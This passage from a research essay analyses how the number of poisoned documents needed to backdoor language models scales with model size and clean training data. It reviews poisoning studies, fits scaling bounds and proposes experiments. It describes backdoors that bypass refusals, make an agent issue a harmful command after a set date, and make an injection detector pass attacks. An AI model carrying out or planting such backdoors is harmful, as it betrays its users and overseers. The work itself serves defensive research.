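Fine-tuning takes little enough compute that researchers can vary poison and clean data separately over a wide range. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger followed them. They used between 1,000 and 100,000 examples, mixed the poison in at random, and repeated each setting five times. The attack's success rate depended almost entirely on the number of poisoned examples, and increasing the dataset a hundredfold made little difference.

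The results for GPT-3.5-turbo were similar. Its language-switching backdoor took 50 to 90 poisoned examples in datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. If it had required a fixed share of the data, 50 poisoned examples in the smallest dataset would have become 5,000 in the largest.

Souly and colleagues also used symbolic regression, a computer search for a formula that fits the data, to look for a weak effect of dataset size. In the formulas they found for fine-tuning, the required count grows roughly as log log n, where n is the number of training examples. For Llama, the count needed for 80% success rises from about 30 at 1,000 examples to about 34 at 100,000. These formulas are only a rough guide. The one for GPT-3.5-turbo gives 32 and 37 at those sizes, well below the 50 to 90 they report from the actual runs, and they warn that small changes to the data or to the permitted operations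 can produce a different equation.

For every poisoned example, the dataset contained one harmful request without the trigger, followed by a refusal. The rest was harmless instructions, and only their number grew independently of the number of poisoned examples. The experiment therefore shows that unrelated clean data hardly dilutes a backdoor, but not what would happen with more refusals per poisoned example.

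In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) varied the numbers of both poisoned and clean conversations for a more complicated behaviour. Their backdoor made an agent issue an extra, harmful command once the date in its instructions reached a chosen year. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter open model, 161 times, with 25 to 3,181 poisoned conversations and 795 to 3,181 clean ones. They counted a run as successful if the agent issued the command in at least 90% of triggered conversations.

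No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when poison made up nearly half of the dataset. Success became common at about 1,000 poisoned examples and above, but showed no steady trend with the poisoned share of the dataset. The amount of clean data varied only fourfold, so this is a weaker test of b than the Llama runs, but it extends the finding to an agent. It also shows that the constant A can be much larger for some backdoors than for others.

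Near the threshold, the success rate depended heavily on the random seed. In one setting, four runs that differed only in their seed ended with almost the same training loss, but their success rates ranged from 23% to 99.7%. Researchers who do only one pretraining run per setting could easily mistake this variation for an effect of N or D.

### Larger models with the same clean data

To measure a directly, a team has to change the model and keep the data the same. In an early example, *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) tested 100 poisoned samples on models with between 770 million and 11 billion parameters. The 3-billion-parameter model misclassified more than twice as many triggered inputs as the smallest. But a second attack, meant to degrade performance on other tasks, affected the largest model less than the other two, according to *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning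 in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2024).

In a later, much broader comparison, Bowen and colleagues fine-tuned 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on datasets of 5,000 examples containing up to 100 poisoned ones. They scored how much of the unwanted behaviour each model had learned and estimated the effect of model size within families.

| Poisoned behaviour | Effect of larger size after five passes through the data | p-value |
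|---|---|---|
| Answering harmful questions | More of the behaviour | 0.001 |
| Political bias | More of the behaviour | 0.022 |
| Writing vulnerable code when a trigger is present | More, but not statistically significant | 0.129 |

Only the last of these is a backdoor, and it has the weakest result. Google's Gemma 2 family probably showed the opposite trend, with larger versions less affected. Without Gemma 2, the effect of size after five passes was significant for all three behaviours. Bowen and colleagues suggest that the exception could come from distillation, in which a model learns from a larger model's outputs, or that the smallest Gemma 2 model is unusually easy to poison. The direction of the effect may therefore differ between families. The lowest non-zero dose was 25 examples in 5,000, or 0.5%, thousands of times the share in the largest pretraining runs.

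These results are scores at a given dose, whereas a is about the number of examples needed. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) comes closer to measuring that number. Lelle trained models to recognise prompt injection, text that tries to hijack a model's instructions, and added poisoned examples to a fixed set of 546 clean ones. The trigger made the models label an attack as harmless. The 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 needed about 23 poisoned examples before the backdoor worked reliably, and the 7-billion-parameter version needed 15 or fewer. With five poisoned examples, the backdoor's success rate was 0% in the smaller model and 58% in the larger one.

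If the formula held, this would imply that a is nearly 0.3 or higher for that task. But some of the apparent advantage of size may come from the training method. Lelle trained LoRA adapters, small sets of added parameters, and left the original model unchanged. An adapter's rank sets its capacity. With 25 poisoned examples, the smaller model reached 53% success at rank 8 and 100% at ranks 16 and 32. At the same rank, a wider model's adapter has more trainable parameters, so comparing two model sizes also compares two adapter sizes.

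The counts don't carry over to pretraining either. At the batch size and number of steps he reports for the smaller model, training used each example between five and six times, so 23 examples produced roughly 130 exposures. Pretraining often uses a document only once.

### Does Hubble contradict a fixed count?

*Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025), a set of open models for studying memorisation, provides the most direct evidence for dilution during pretraining. The team varied model size and the amount of clean text independently, training models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on either 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. They inserted book passages, invented biographies, test questions and other texts into some of the training sets, with between 1 and 256 copies of each. The larger dataset was about 22 times the Chinchilla-optimal amount for the smaller model and 3.7 times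 for the larger one.

Both proposed effects appeared. After the same number of copies, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens had memorised nearly every kind of text less well than the one trained on 100 billion. The larger model also memorised texts after fewer copies than the smaller one. In the formula, a and b are therefore both positive for memorised text.

Timing also mattered. When Wei and colleagues inserted the texts only during the first quarter of a 1-billion-parameter model's training, the finished model had not memorised them. Inserting them only during the last quarter led to more memorisation than spreading the copies over the whole run. This fits the forgetting that Chang and colleagues observed.

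Wei and colleagues conclude that memorisation depends on how often a text appears relative to the size of the corpus. If that were also true of backdoors, the fixed count would be wrong. Their data show that dilution happens, but with only two corpus sizes, five times apart, and copy numbers that rise in fourfold steps, they cannot easily show that the number of copies must grow in full proportion to the corpus. Even for memorised text, b could be well below 1.

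The model also has to learn different things in the two kinds of experiment. To complete an invented biography, it must store arbitrary details, such as a birthday or an email address, that appear only in copies of that one text. The rest of the corpus contains many other biographies with similar wording and different details, which may interfere. A gibberish backdoor is a single rule. The 250 documents differ, but all of them teach that rule, and no clean document gives the trigger another meaning.

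Some of the Hubble results support this distinction. When the 1-billion- and 8-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens, even one copy of a test question raised their accuracy on three sets of inserted questions. Apart from small gains in a few settings, they did no better on unseen questions from the same tests, so they had memorised answers without learning the task. When the team replaced identical biographies with paraphrases, the 8-billion-parameter model became better at giving a person's details from the name alone, provided there were enough repetitions. In the experiments by Chang and colleagues, exact copies gave a larger immediate gain than paraphrases, but that gain faded faster. Models seem to retain a fact longer when they see varied examples of it than when they see repeated copies of one text.

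The two findings are compatible, but nobody has shown that they differ because recalling a text is different from learning a rule. None of the texts inserted in Hubble contained a trigger. A direct test would put a backdoor and a set of memorisation texts into the same pretraining runs and increase the amount of clean data. If recall of the texts weakened while the backdoor did not, that would support this explanation. The extra texts would add very little to the training data, since all the insertions in Hubble made up only 0.08% of the smaller corpus.

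The answer matters most for backdoors that need both kinds of learning. The agents that Hu and colleagues poisoned had to connect a trigger to an action and reproduce a particular command exactly. Reproducing a command is more like memorising a text than producing gibberish is, so clean data might dilute this backdoor even if it has no effect on one that only produces gibberish.

### When clean data makes poison stronger

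Adding clean data can also strengthen the effect of poisoned data instead of diluting it. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-8B write lists of numbers while under an instruction to answer only in German. The lists contained no German. The researchers attached a particular user name to them as a trigger and fine-tuned a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B on 5,000 of these lists. The new model never answered ordinary questions in German. When they added 100,000 lists from a model without the instruction, under other names or none, it answered in German 72% of the time if the trigger name was present and never otherwise.

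Extra training time was not the cause, because an equally long run on the poisoned lists alone had no effect. Using twenty times as many poisoned lists did not make up for the missing clean data either, and gave at most 4% German answers.

The team found the same pattern in three other settings, shown here with the share of triggered inputs that produced the unwanted behaviour.

| Setting | Poison without the matching clean data | Poison with it |
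|---|---|---|
| Outdated bird names leading to a 19th-century persona (Qwen3-8B) | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Examples of cheating on tasks leading to wider misbehaviour (Qwen3-8B) | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Mislabelled images of digits (a small classifier) | 9.8% | 60.5% |

Clarke and colleagues explain this as a problem of assigning credit. In the poisoned lists, the trigger and the task always occur together, so the model can't tell which of them goes with speaking German. It links German to the task, which has no effect in ordinary conversation. Clean lists show the same task without German, and this leaves the trigger as the explanation. Their simplified version is a ridge regression, a linear fit that penalises large coefficients. With new letters to avoid confusion with a and b, the share of the behaviour that appears after the trigger is

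L = 1 / (1 + c/K + c/(g + qM))

K is the number of poisoned examples and M the number of clean ones. The factor q runs from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for data that matches the poison in everything but the trigger and the behaviour. The constants c and g reflect how strongly the fit resists linking the behaviour to the trigger and to the task, respectively. With the team's illustrative values, c = 1,500 and g = 50, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L = 3%. Adding 100,000 perfectly matched clean examples raises L to 76%. If q is zero, clean data has no effect on L. L cannot exceed 1/(1 + c/K) however much matched data is added, so a minimum amount of poison is still necessary. In the German experiment, that minimum was about 500 examples.

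The experiments gave mostly consistent results on the role of q. Replacing all the clean number lists with general instructions brought German answers back to 0%. In the image experiment, adding other digits instead of matching ones slightly weakened the backdoor. But in the cheating experiment, some general instruction data still had a small effect.

Pallakonda and colleagues found that clean conversations helped the attacker in a related way. They looked at runs in which the agent learned the harmful command. When there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, the agent used the command almost only in triggered conversations in 31 of 36 runs. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, it did so in only 7 of 27. The clean conversations matched the poisoned ones apart from the year and the extra command, so they taught the agent when not to run it.

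Clarke and colleagues did not test pretraining, so their results don't show that larger pretraining datasets make backdoors easier to plant. Even the smallest pretraining runs include an enormous amount of ordinary text without the trigger. This text already provides the contrast that was missing from the 5,000 lists, so adding more may have no further effect. Clarke and colleagues also found that the effect weakened again at very low poison rates, once a batch contained fewer than one poisoned example on average. A few hundred poisoned documents in a pretraining corpus are far below that rate.

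The sign of b seems to depend on the kind of clean data. Unrelated examples had almost no effect in the Llama runs, matching examples without the trigger can help the attacker, and examples that contradict the planted behaviour can remove it. D alone does not capture these differences. If a team trains its larger models on a different mixture of web pages, code and books, a change in K\* might come from the mixture rather than the amount of data.

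### Changing size and text separately

The smallest design that can separate the two effects trains models of two sizes on two amounts of clean text, in all four combinations, with enough poison counts in each to locate K\*. Comparing the two sizes at the same D gives a, and comparing the two amounts of text at the same N gives b. The fourth combination tests the formula. If extra text raises K\* by a different factor in the large model than in the small one, b is not a constant, and the formula needs to be changed before it is extended to larger models.

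The clean text should come from the same mixture throughout, and the team should hold the batch size steady or vary it deliberately. The team should also not repeat the smaller dataset to reach the larger D, because a second pass would show the model every poisoned document again, doubling the number of exposures without changing the number of poisoned documents.

A useful estimate of b at small sizes would take fairly little compute. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so a 600-million-parameter model trained on 320 tokens per parameter, 16 times the Chinchilla-optimal amount, would need about 3% of the compute of the 13-billion-parameter run. Over that 16-fold increase in text, K\* would double if b were 0.25 and quadruple if it were 0.5. Repeating the comparison on a model large enough to show whether b stays the same as N grows would take much more compute.

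## Fitting a curve to few model sizes and extending it

If we knew the exponents a and b, the formula K\* = A × N^(−a) × D^b would give a threshold for a model of any size. The 72 models that Souly and colleagues trained cannot determine a and b, because they cover only four sizes and three widely spaced poison counts. They do set upper limits on the exponents, which we can use to calculate how far the threshold for a larger model could be from 250.

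### How steep a trend the results allow

For all eight combinations of model size and training text, 100 documents failed and 250 worked. The steepest upward trend consistent with these results therefore has K\* just above 100 for the smallest model and at 250 for the largest.

For Chinchilla-optimal models, K\* is proportional to N^(b − a). Between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, N grows by a factor of 21.7 and K\* by a factor of 2.5 at most, so

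21.7^(b − a) ≤ 2.5

b − a ≤ ln 2.5 / ln 21.7 = 0.916 / 3.08 ≈ 0.30

A Chinchilla-optimal model with 405 billion parameters, the size of Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, is 31.2 times as large as the 13-billion-parameter model. With an exponent of 0.30, it would require about 700 documents (250 × 31.2^0.30), compared with about 7,800 at a fixed poison rate. The same reasoning also allows a downward trend, with K\* falling from 250 to just above 100 over the tested sizes, in which case 36 documents could be enough at 405 billion parameters.

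The limit on b alone is much looser, because Souly and colleagues varied the training text at a fixed model size only from half to double the optimal amount, a factor of four:

b ≤ ln 2.5 / ln 4 = 0.916 / 1.386 ≈ 0.66

This matters for overtrained models. A 13-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens would see 57.7 times as much text as the one in the experiment. With an exponent of 0.66, the document count would rise from 250 to about 3,600 (250 × 57.7^0.66). If it grew in proportion to the data, it would be about 14,400.

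The figure of 3,600 is cautiously high. For b to be as high as 0.66, K\* must be about 100 at half the optimal amount of text and 250 at double, which puts it near 158 at the optimal amount. This must hold at both 600 million and 2 billion parameters, which is possible only if a equals b. A single formula for all sizes would then also give 158 for the 13-billion-parameter model, and the prediction for 15 trillion tokens would drop to 2,300. If model size has no effect, the prediction drops much further, because the eight combinations then form one series from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, a 43-fold range, and b can be no higher than 0.24.

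| Model to be predicted | Assumption | Largest exponent | Largest K\* | K\* at a fixed poison rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 405 billion parameters, 8.1 trillion tokens | One power law for Chinchilla-optimal models | b − a = 0.30 | 700 | 7,800 |
| 13 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | The same b at every size, but A may differ | b = 0.66 | 3,600 | 14,400 |
| 13 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | One formula for all eight combinations | b = 0.66 | 2,300 | 14,400 |
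| 13 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | One formula, and model size has no effect | b = 0.24 | 670 | 14,400 |

All of these numbers depend on a power law holding both inside and far outside the tested range. They also depend on 100 and 250 being exact limits, although three seeds per setting can't rule out a threshold slightly outside them. And they are upper bounds, so a constant threshold fits the results just as well.

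The learning curves slightly narrow the range of b − a. In the runs with 250 poisoned documents, the smallest model began to produce gibberish after training on about 150 to 250 of them, and the two largest after about 100 to 125. If those counts were thresholds, b − a would be between about −0.06 and −0.30.

Comparing the 250-document runs with the 500-document runs provides some extra evidence. By the time a model has seen its hundredth poisoned document, it has seen twice as much clean text in a 250-document run as in a 500-document run. Souly and colleagues plotted success in both kinds of run against the number of poisoned documents seen and found that this number largely determined success, more consistently in the larger models.

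However, the point at which gibberish starts is not the same as K\*. Later poisoned documents can strengthen a backdoor that appears early, whereas a model trained on only 125 poisoned documents would have to keep the backdoor until training ends. The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters, also usually falls during training, so a document may have less effect near the end than at the start. The many measurements in a curve also all come from the same run, so three seeds still provide only three runs, however often each is tested.

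### The formulas in Appendix J

In Appendix J, Souly and colleagues describe their symbolic regression, which used an evolutionary algorithm to repeatedly alter candidate formulas and keep the ones that fit best. The formulas could contain addition, multiplication, division, powers and logarithms. The team accepted only formulas with an average error below 0.01 on held-out data, or one percentage point of attack success. From these, they chose the simplest one containing the success rate, the dataset size n and the number of poisoned samples, here called k.

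| Experiment | Fitted success rate | Average error | How k grows with n at a fixed success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.86 × n^(−0.86^k) | 0.007 | as log log n |
| Fine-tuning GPT-3.5-turbo | (2/n)^(0.9^k) | 0.008 | as log log n |
| Resumed pretraining of Pythia | 0.0047^(0.37^k) | 0.01 | not at all |

To find how many poisoned examples the Llama formula requires for 80% success, set it equal to 0.8 and solve for k:

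0.8 = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^k)

0.86^k × ln n = ln(0.86/0.8) = 0.0723

k = ln(ln n / 0.0723) / 0.151

The answer is about 30 poisoned examples for a dataset of 1,000 examples, 34 for 100,000 and 39 for a trillion. It grows this slowly because dataset size enters only through ln n, while each extra poisoned example cuts the exponent by 14%.

The last of those three numbers is an extrapolation to a dataset ten million times larger than the largest in the experiment, and it depends on the choice of formula. A power law through the first two points has an exponent of only 0.023 and is indistinguishable from the log log curve with the available data, but it gives 49 at a trillion examples. The Llama formula also can't produce a success rate above 86%, so it has no solution for a threshold of 90%.

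The selection rule required formulas to contain n, so the presence of n in the two fine-tuning formulas doesn't show that dataset size matters. The Pythia formula has no n, so the team must have relaxed the rule there.

I think the missing n in the Pythia formula is only weak evidence that b is zero in pretraining. At 80% success, the formula gives k = 3.2, which can hardly be a number of samples. That value fits the test in which the team trained three Pythia checkpoints on entirely poisoned batches and saw high success after four batches, so k probably counts batches of 1,024 samples. If so, the formula has the same weakness as that test, whose steps were too coarse to show a moderate effect of clean data.

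Souly and colleagues warn that many functions behave alike over the range they studied, so their formulas are sensitive to small changes in the data.

### A break beyond the last data point

So far the possible curves have all been smooth. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, studied curves that follow one power law up to some point and then change to another. With a single change of slope, or break, their formula is

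y = y₀ + B × x^(−c₀) × (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f)

x is the quantity being scaled, such as model size or data, and y is the measured result. The break comes at x = d. Ignoring the constant y₀, the slope on logarithmic axes is −c₀ well before the break and −(c₀ + c₁) well after it. A small f makes the change sudden. In a comparison with four simpler formulas, this family gave the best predictions for larger scales on 69% of the image-classification tasks and 75% of the language tasks.

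Even so, it couldn't predict a sharp break from data on only one side of the break. Caballero and colleagues trained small models to add four-digit numbers and found a break at about 415 training examples. To predict the rest of the curve, they needed results from datasets of at least 720 examples, even though each point was an average over more than a thousand seeds. They still needed points from 415 upwards when they repeated the exercise on simulated data with no noise, so more seeds below the break would not have helped.

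A poisoning threshold could have a break of this kind if models forget a backdoor whose documents come too far apart. In the notation above, with y₀ = 0, c₀ = 0 and c₁ = −1, the flat stretch and the rise after it are

K\* = K₀ × (1 + (D/d)^(1/f))^f

Suppose that K₀ is 250 and that a sharp break comes just after 260 billion tokens. The results for all 72 models would be the same, but the 13-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens would need 14,400 documents. The ceiling of 3,600 would be wrong because it was calculated assuming no break. A flat stretch at the start is not unusual. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) points out that many scaling curves stay near their starting level before they begin to follow a power law.

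Four model sizes are also too few to fit the broken form, which has six unknown constants with one break and three more for each further break. Caballero and colleagues fitted it to the published GPT-3 results for seven of the eight model sizes. For some tasks, the fit correctly predicted the results for the eighth, which was more than ten times larger than any of the others. For many other tasks, seven sizes weren't enough, because results vary more between seeds when scaling model size than when scaling other quantities.

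### Trends that the design can hide or create

Widely spaced doses can hide a real difference between models. Lelle saw the difference between his two prompt-injection models only because he tested closely spaced doses. In the smaller model, the backdoor became detectable at 15 poisoned examples, worked about half the time at 19 and worked more than 90% of the time at 23, while in the larger model it was already reliable at 15 or fewer. If he had tested only five and 25 examples, both models would have been below 90% at five and above it at 25, so their thresholds would have looked the same.

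Doses that are too high provide no information about the threshold. *TARE* (2026), a study of backdoor defences, includes a supplementary experiment on a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, with three seeds per dose. With 50 poisoned documents, the success rate was between 60% and 79% on the most lenient of three measures. It reached 100% by 250 documents and was still 100% at 1,000. Because a success rate can't rise above 100%, the backdoor might still have been growing stronger, so the study also measured how far the trigger shifted the model's predicted probabilities, which doesn't have that limit. That shift got slightly smaller at higher doses. Runs at 500 or 1,000 documents are useful for checking that the attack works, but estimating K\* requires doses at which it sometimes fails.

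Poisoning with 50 documents partly succeeded, while poisoning with 100 documents failed in the 72-model experiment. The two results don't contradict each other, because the models, training and measures differ. Those differences also make it unwise to put thresholds from different laboratories on one curve and attribute the variation to scale.

Within a single laboratory, a trend can appear because something else changed along with model size. Hu and colleagues tested fixed numbers of poisoned documents, but each of their three model sizes had a different amount of clean text, so those runs cannot separate a from b. A change in learning rate can also produce a trend, and is easier to overlook. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo on 1,000 examples, the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90, a factor of 4.5, as they cut the learning rate to a sixteenth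 and left the model and clean data unchanged. By comparison, the three doses in the pretraining experiment allow for a change of at most a factor of 2.5 across all sizes.

Developers commonly use lower learning rates for larger models. If lower rates also raise K\* in pretraining, K\* would increase as models grow, and a fit that contains only N and D would attribute the increase to one of them. The increase could also hide a real advantage that larger models give the attacker. A team can address this by training a few small models at the large model's learning rate.

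### How the Chinchilla fit went wrong

The rule of 20 tokens per parameter itself comes from a study with a fitting mistake. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models and estimated the best balance of size and data in three ways. For the third, they fitted a formula for the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, and the other two terms shrink as N and D grow. A and B here are unrelated to the poisoning formulas. The exponents determine how a developer should divide extra compute between a larger model and more text.

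In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 245 of the data points from a published chart, reading each model's loss from the colour of its dot. They refitted the formula to 240 of them, and the new fit implied about 20 tokens per parameter. The original fit had implied about 70, which contradicted the other two methods and the way Hoffmann and colleagues had trained Chinchilla.

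One cause was that Hoffmann and colleagues averaged the errors over their data points instead of adding them up, and the smaller numbers led the fitting program to stop before it found the best values. The other was that the paper rounded its exponents. It printed the data exponent, 0.2849, as 0.28, which makes the data term about 13% too large at 100 billion tokens.

The early stop also made the result look far too certain. The paper gave a range of 0.454 to 0.455 for β/(α + β), the exponent that sets how quickly the best model size grows with compute. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that such precision would take about 600,000 training runs. Their own interval is about fifty times wider and, at 10^26 operations of training compute, is consistent with 4 to 40 tokens per parameter.

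*Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026), a later paper on reading data from charts, repeated the check and got an interval about 0.045 wide, close to the one from 2024. It also reproduced the narrow interval by using a common shortcut in the bootstrap, a method that estimates uncertainty by drawing many random samples from the data and fitting each one. The shortcut is to start every fit from the original answer. The fitting program may then barely change that answer, so the fits seem to agree and the interval comes out narrow.

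The fit also depends on which models are included. Besiroglu and colleagues left out five models with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter because the formula fitted them badly. Including them raises the estimate of β from 0.37 to 0.45, although they make up only 2% of the points. The recommended ratio changes less, to about 26 tokens per parameter.

None of this overturned the main advice to increase model size and data together, which still held when *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) deliberately altered the original analysis in several ways. The same paper reviews an older disagreement between Hoffmann and colleagues and a 2020 study by Jared Kaplan and colleagues. One re-analysis traced much of the disagreement to the 2020 study's parameter count, which left out the embeddings, the part of a model that turns tokens into numbers. Another attributed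 it to differences in how the two teams counted compute and tuned their training.

A poisoning fit relies on much weaker data. Hoffmann and colleagues had hundreds of runs and a loss that changes smoothly, but the best ratio at large scale was still uncertain by a factor of ten. The 72 poisoned models give eight values of K\*, each known only to within a factor of 2.5.

### An exponent that depends on the regime

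Theory might make up for missing data by showing which exponent to expect. The most detailed attempt for pretraining is the solvable model by Halder and colleagues, and its main result is that more than one exponent can be right. The exponent relates the poison rate, ε, to the damage on clean text, and the model does not include a backdoor.

If the training objective changes smoothly with ε, and the model starts from the best solution for clean data, a small amount of poison should do damage in proportion to ε². In the experiments, the damage to language models instead followed a power of ε that was not a whole number and drifted during training. At one fixed point in training, the exponent was higher for larger models.

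Their explanation relies on rare, extreme examples. In their simplified model, a linear regression, the chance that an example's size exceeds u falls as u^(−q), so a smaller q makes extreme examples more common. The learner cuts off everything beyond a chosen level. A higher cut-off keeps more of the useful signal in rare clean examples, but it also gives the poison more influence. The cut-off that minimizes damage balances these two effects, and it depends on the amount of data per parameter.

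When each parameter has only a few examples, most parameters never meet any poison. Those that do have too little clean data to outweigh it, and each suffers an error of about u². The total damage, with constants C₁ and C₂, is

C₁ × u^(−q) + C₂ × ε × u²

The best cut-off grows as ε^(−1/(q+2)), and the damage at that cut-off is proportional to ε^(q/(q+2)).

When data is plentiful, every parameter meets both clean and poisoned examples, and the poison is diluted everywhere. The damage becomes

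(C₃ × u^(−(q−1)) + C₄ × ε × u)²

The best cut-off now grows as ε^(−1/q), and the damage is proportional to ε^(2 − 2/q).

For q = 2, the exponents are 0.5 and 1. Cutting the poison rate to a hundredth would cut the damage to a tenth with an exponent of 0.5 and to a hundredth with an exponent of 1. The simulation results matched this, with the fitted exponent falling from 1 to 0.5 as the number of parameters per example increased.

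Halder and colleagues say that the link from this regression to real language models depends on assumptions nobody has yet established, and that very low poison rates need more experiments. They measured neither triggers nor attack success, so their exponents can't be used for a or b. But the theory includes an exponent that changes with the ratio of data to parameters, which is also what distinguishes a Chinchilla-optimal model from an overtrained one. If backdoors behaved similarly, a value of b measured at 10 to 40 tokens per parameter might not apply at 1,000.

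### A better fitting plan

Some of these problems have fairly simple remedies, and the limits calculated above show how much each remedy would help. The table is based on the assumptions that the new results will be as flat as the old ones and, again, that a power law holds.

| Experiment | Limit on the exponent | Largest K\* it would allow |
|---|---|---|
| The existing runs | b − a ≤ 0.30 | 700 at 405 billion parameters |
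| The same sizes, with six doses from 100 to 250, each 20% above the last | b − a ≤ 0.06 | 310 at 405 billion parameters |
| The same doses, with a 70-billion-parameter model added | b − a ≤ 0.19 | 350 at 405 billion parameters |
| The existing runs | b ≤ 0.66 | 3,600 for 13 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens |
| The same doses, with a 600-million-parameter model on up to 320 tokens per parameter | b ≤ 0.26 | 730 for 13 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens |

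Testing more closely spaced doses on the existing model sizes would tighten the limit slightly more than adding a 70-billion-parameter model at the old doses. But only the larger model could reveal a break in the trend between 13 and 70 billion parameters.

Doses 20% apart raise a problem of their own, which is that runs near the threshold sometimes succeed and sometimes fail. A team should therefore fit the probability p that a training run ends with a working backdoor:

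p = 1 / (1 + (K₅₀/K)^s)

K₅₀ is the count at which half of the runs succeed, and s sets how steeply the curve rises. If "reliable" means that 80% of runs succeed, then K\* = K₅₀ × 4^(1/s). Lelle's results for the smaller model suggest how steep such a curve can be, although he reported average attack success rather than the share of runs that succeeded. A curve that passes through 50% at 19 examples and 90% at 23 has an s of about 11.5, and it climbs from 10% to 90% while the dose increases by less than half. A rise that steep could fall entirely between doses of 100 and 250.

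This fits what Pallakonda and colleagues saw in their agent, where the number of poisoned examples determined whether the agent learned the backdoor but not how strong the backdoor then became. When outcomes are mostly all or nothing, the average success rate over several seeds may not match any of the runs. They also trained four seeds per setting where the result was in doubt, which is a sensible use of limited runs.

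The team can then fit all its runs together by writing

K₅₀ = A × (N / 13 billion)^(−a) × (D / 260 billion)^b

The fit uses every run, including the failures, to estimate a and b, without first reducing each model size to a single threshold. Dividing N and D by reference values makes predictions less sensitive to rounding errors like the one in the Chinchilla paper. If D is counted in single tokens, an error of 0.005 in b changes the prediction at 15 trillion tokens by about 16%, compared with 2% if D is divided by 260 billion tokens.

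The model sizes should be evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. Souly and colleagues increased theirs by factors of 3.3, 3.5 and then only 1.9, so the last step adds less than the others. Starting from their smallest model and multiplying by about 3.3 each time gives 0.6, 2, 7, 22 and 74 billion parameters. The team should also vary the amount of text at two or more of these sizes, because Chinchilla-optimal models alone can only be used to estimate b − a.

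To choose between a plain power law and a broken one, Caballero and colleagues suggest setting aside the few largest points, fitting each form to the rest and keeping the one that best predicts those points. A plain power law would pass this test too easily on the existing results. Fitted to the three smaller sizes, it allows a threshold anywhere from about 80 to 315 documents at 13 billion parameters, which includes the entire observed range of 100 to 250. The test would be worth doing with more closely spaced doses, because the power law could then fail it.

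To estimate uncertainty, the team should resample whole training runs and restart every fit from several starting points. Treating checkpoints from the same run as separate observations would make the intervals too narrow, as the Chinchilla intervals were. Even a correct interval accounts only for the curves the team has considered, so the team has to judge the probability that the trend breaks beyond the range of the data and state that this is a judgement.

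Finally, the team should register its prediction publicly before the largest run begins. The registration should include the formula, the fitting code, the doses, the criterion for success, the rules for excluding runs, a range for K\*, and what each outcome would mean. For a Chinchilla-optimal model with 405 billion parameters, success with 250 documents would rule out a fixed poison rate extrapolated from the 13-billion-parameter model. Repeated failure with well over 700 would mean that no single power law fits both the new model and the original 72. A result between those two counts would be compatible with a slow rise, and how tightly it constrained the slope would depend on the spacing of the doses and the number of seeds.

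## Full pretraining runs above 13 billion parameters

A full pretraining run starts from random weights and spreads the poisoned documents throughout training. A backdoor that works at the end has persisted through long stretches of clean text and every change in the learning rate, conditions that shorter experiments reproduce only in part.

After short runs with concentrated poison, Souly and colleagues continued training three of the Pythia models on clean data for at least 1,700 more steps. All three backdoors worked almost perfectly when the poisoning stopped, but they faded at different speeds. One faded faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps. How well a backdoor works just after a short period of poisoning is therefore a poor guide to how well it will work at the end of a long run.

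A larger full run would also test longer gaps between poisoned documents. With 250 poisoned documents, a Chinchilla-optimal 70-billion-parameter model would train on about 5.6 billion tokens between one and the next, compared with one billion in the 13-billion-parameter runs. If models forget a backdoor when the gap gets too long, the forgetting might start to appear at this scale.

### The price of a run

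Training a dense model takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, two to make the prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. Total compute is therefore

C = 6 × N × D

For a Chinchilla-optimal model, D = 20N and C = 120N², so a model with ten times the parameters needs a hundred times the compute.

The cost estimates convert operations to dollars by assuming that one GPU sustains 400 trillion operations per second and rents for $2 an hour. Both are round figures for planning, and the price is not a quote. Cost is proportional to the rental price and inversely proportional to the speed, so readers with better figures can rescale the results.

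*Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes an open Swiss model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens. Meta also trained its Llama 3 models on 15 trillion tokens, according to Wei and colleagues, and the largest has 405 billion parameters.

| Training | Operations | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 13-billion-parameter model, 260 billion tokens | 2.0 × 10²² | 14,000 | $28,000 |
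| All 72 models of the original study | 2.5 × 10²³ | 175,000 | $350,000 |
| One 70-billion-parameter model, 1.4 trillion tokens | 5.9 × 10²³ | 410,000 | $820,000 |
| Apertus, 70 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 4.4 million | $8.8 million |
| One 405-billion-parameter model, 8.1 trillion tokens | 2.0 × 10²⁵ | 13.7 million | $27 million |
| Llama 3, 405 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 25 million | $51 million |

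The costs leave out crashed runs, staff, post-training and testing. The same sum is impossible for closed models of undisclosed size.

### Why not copy the original grid?

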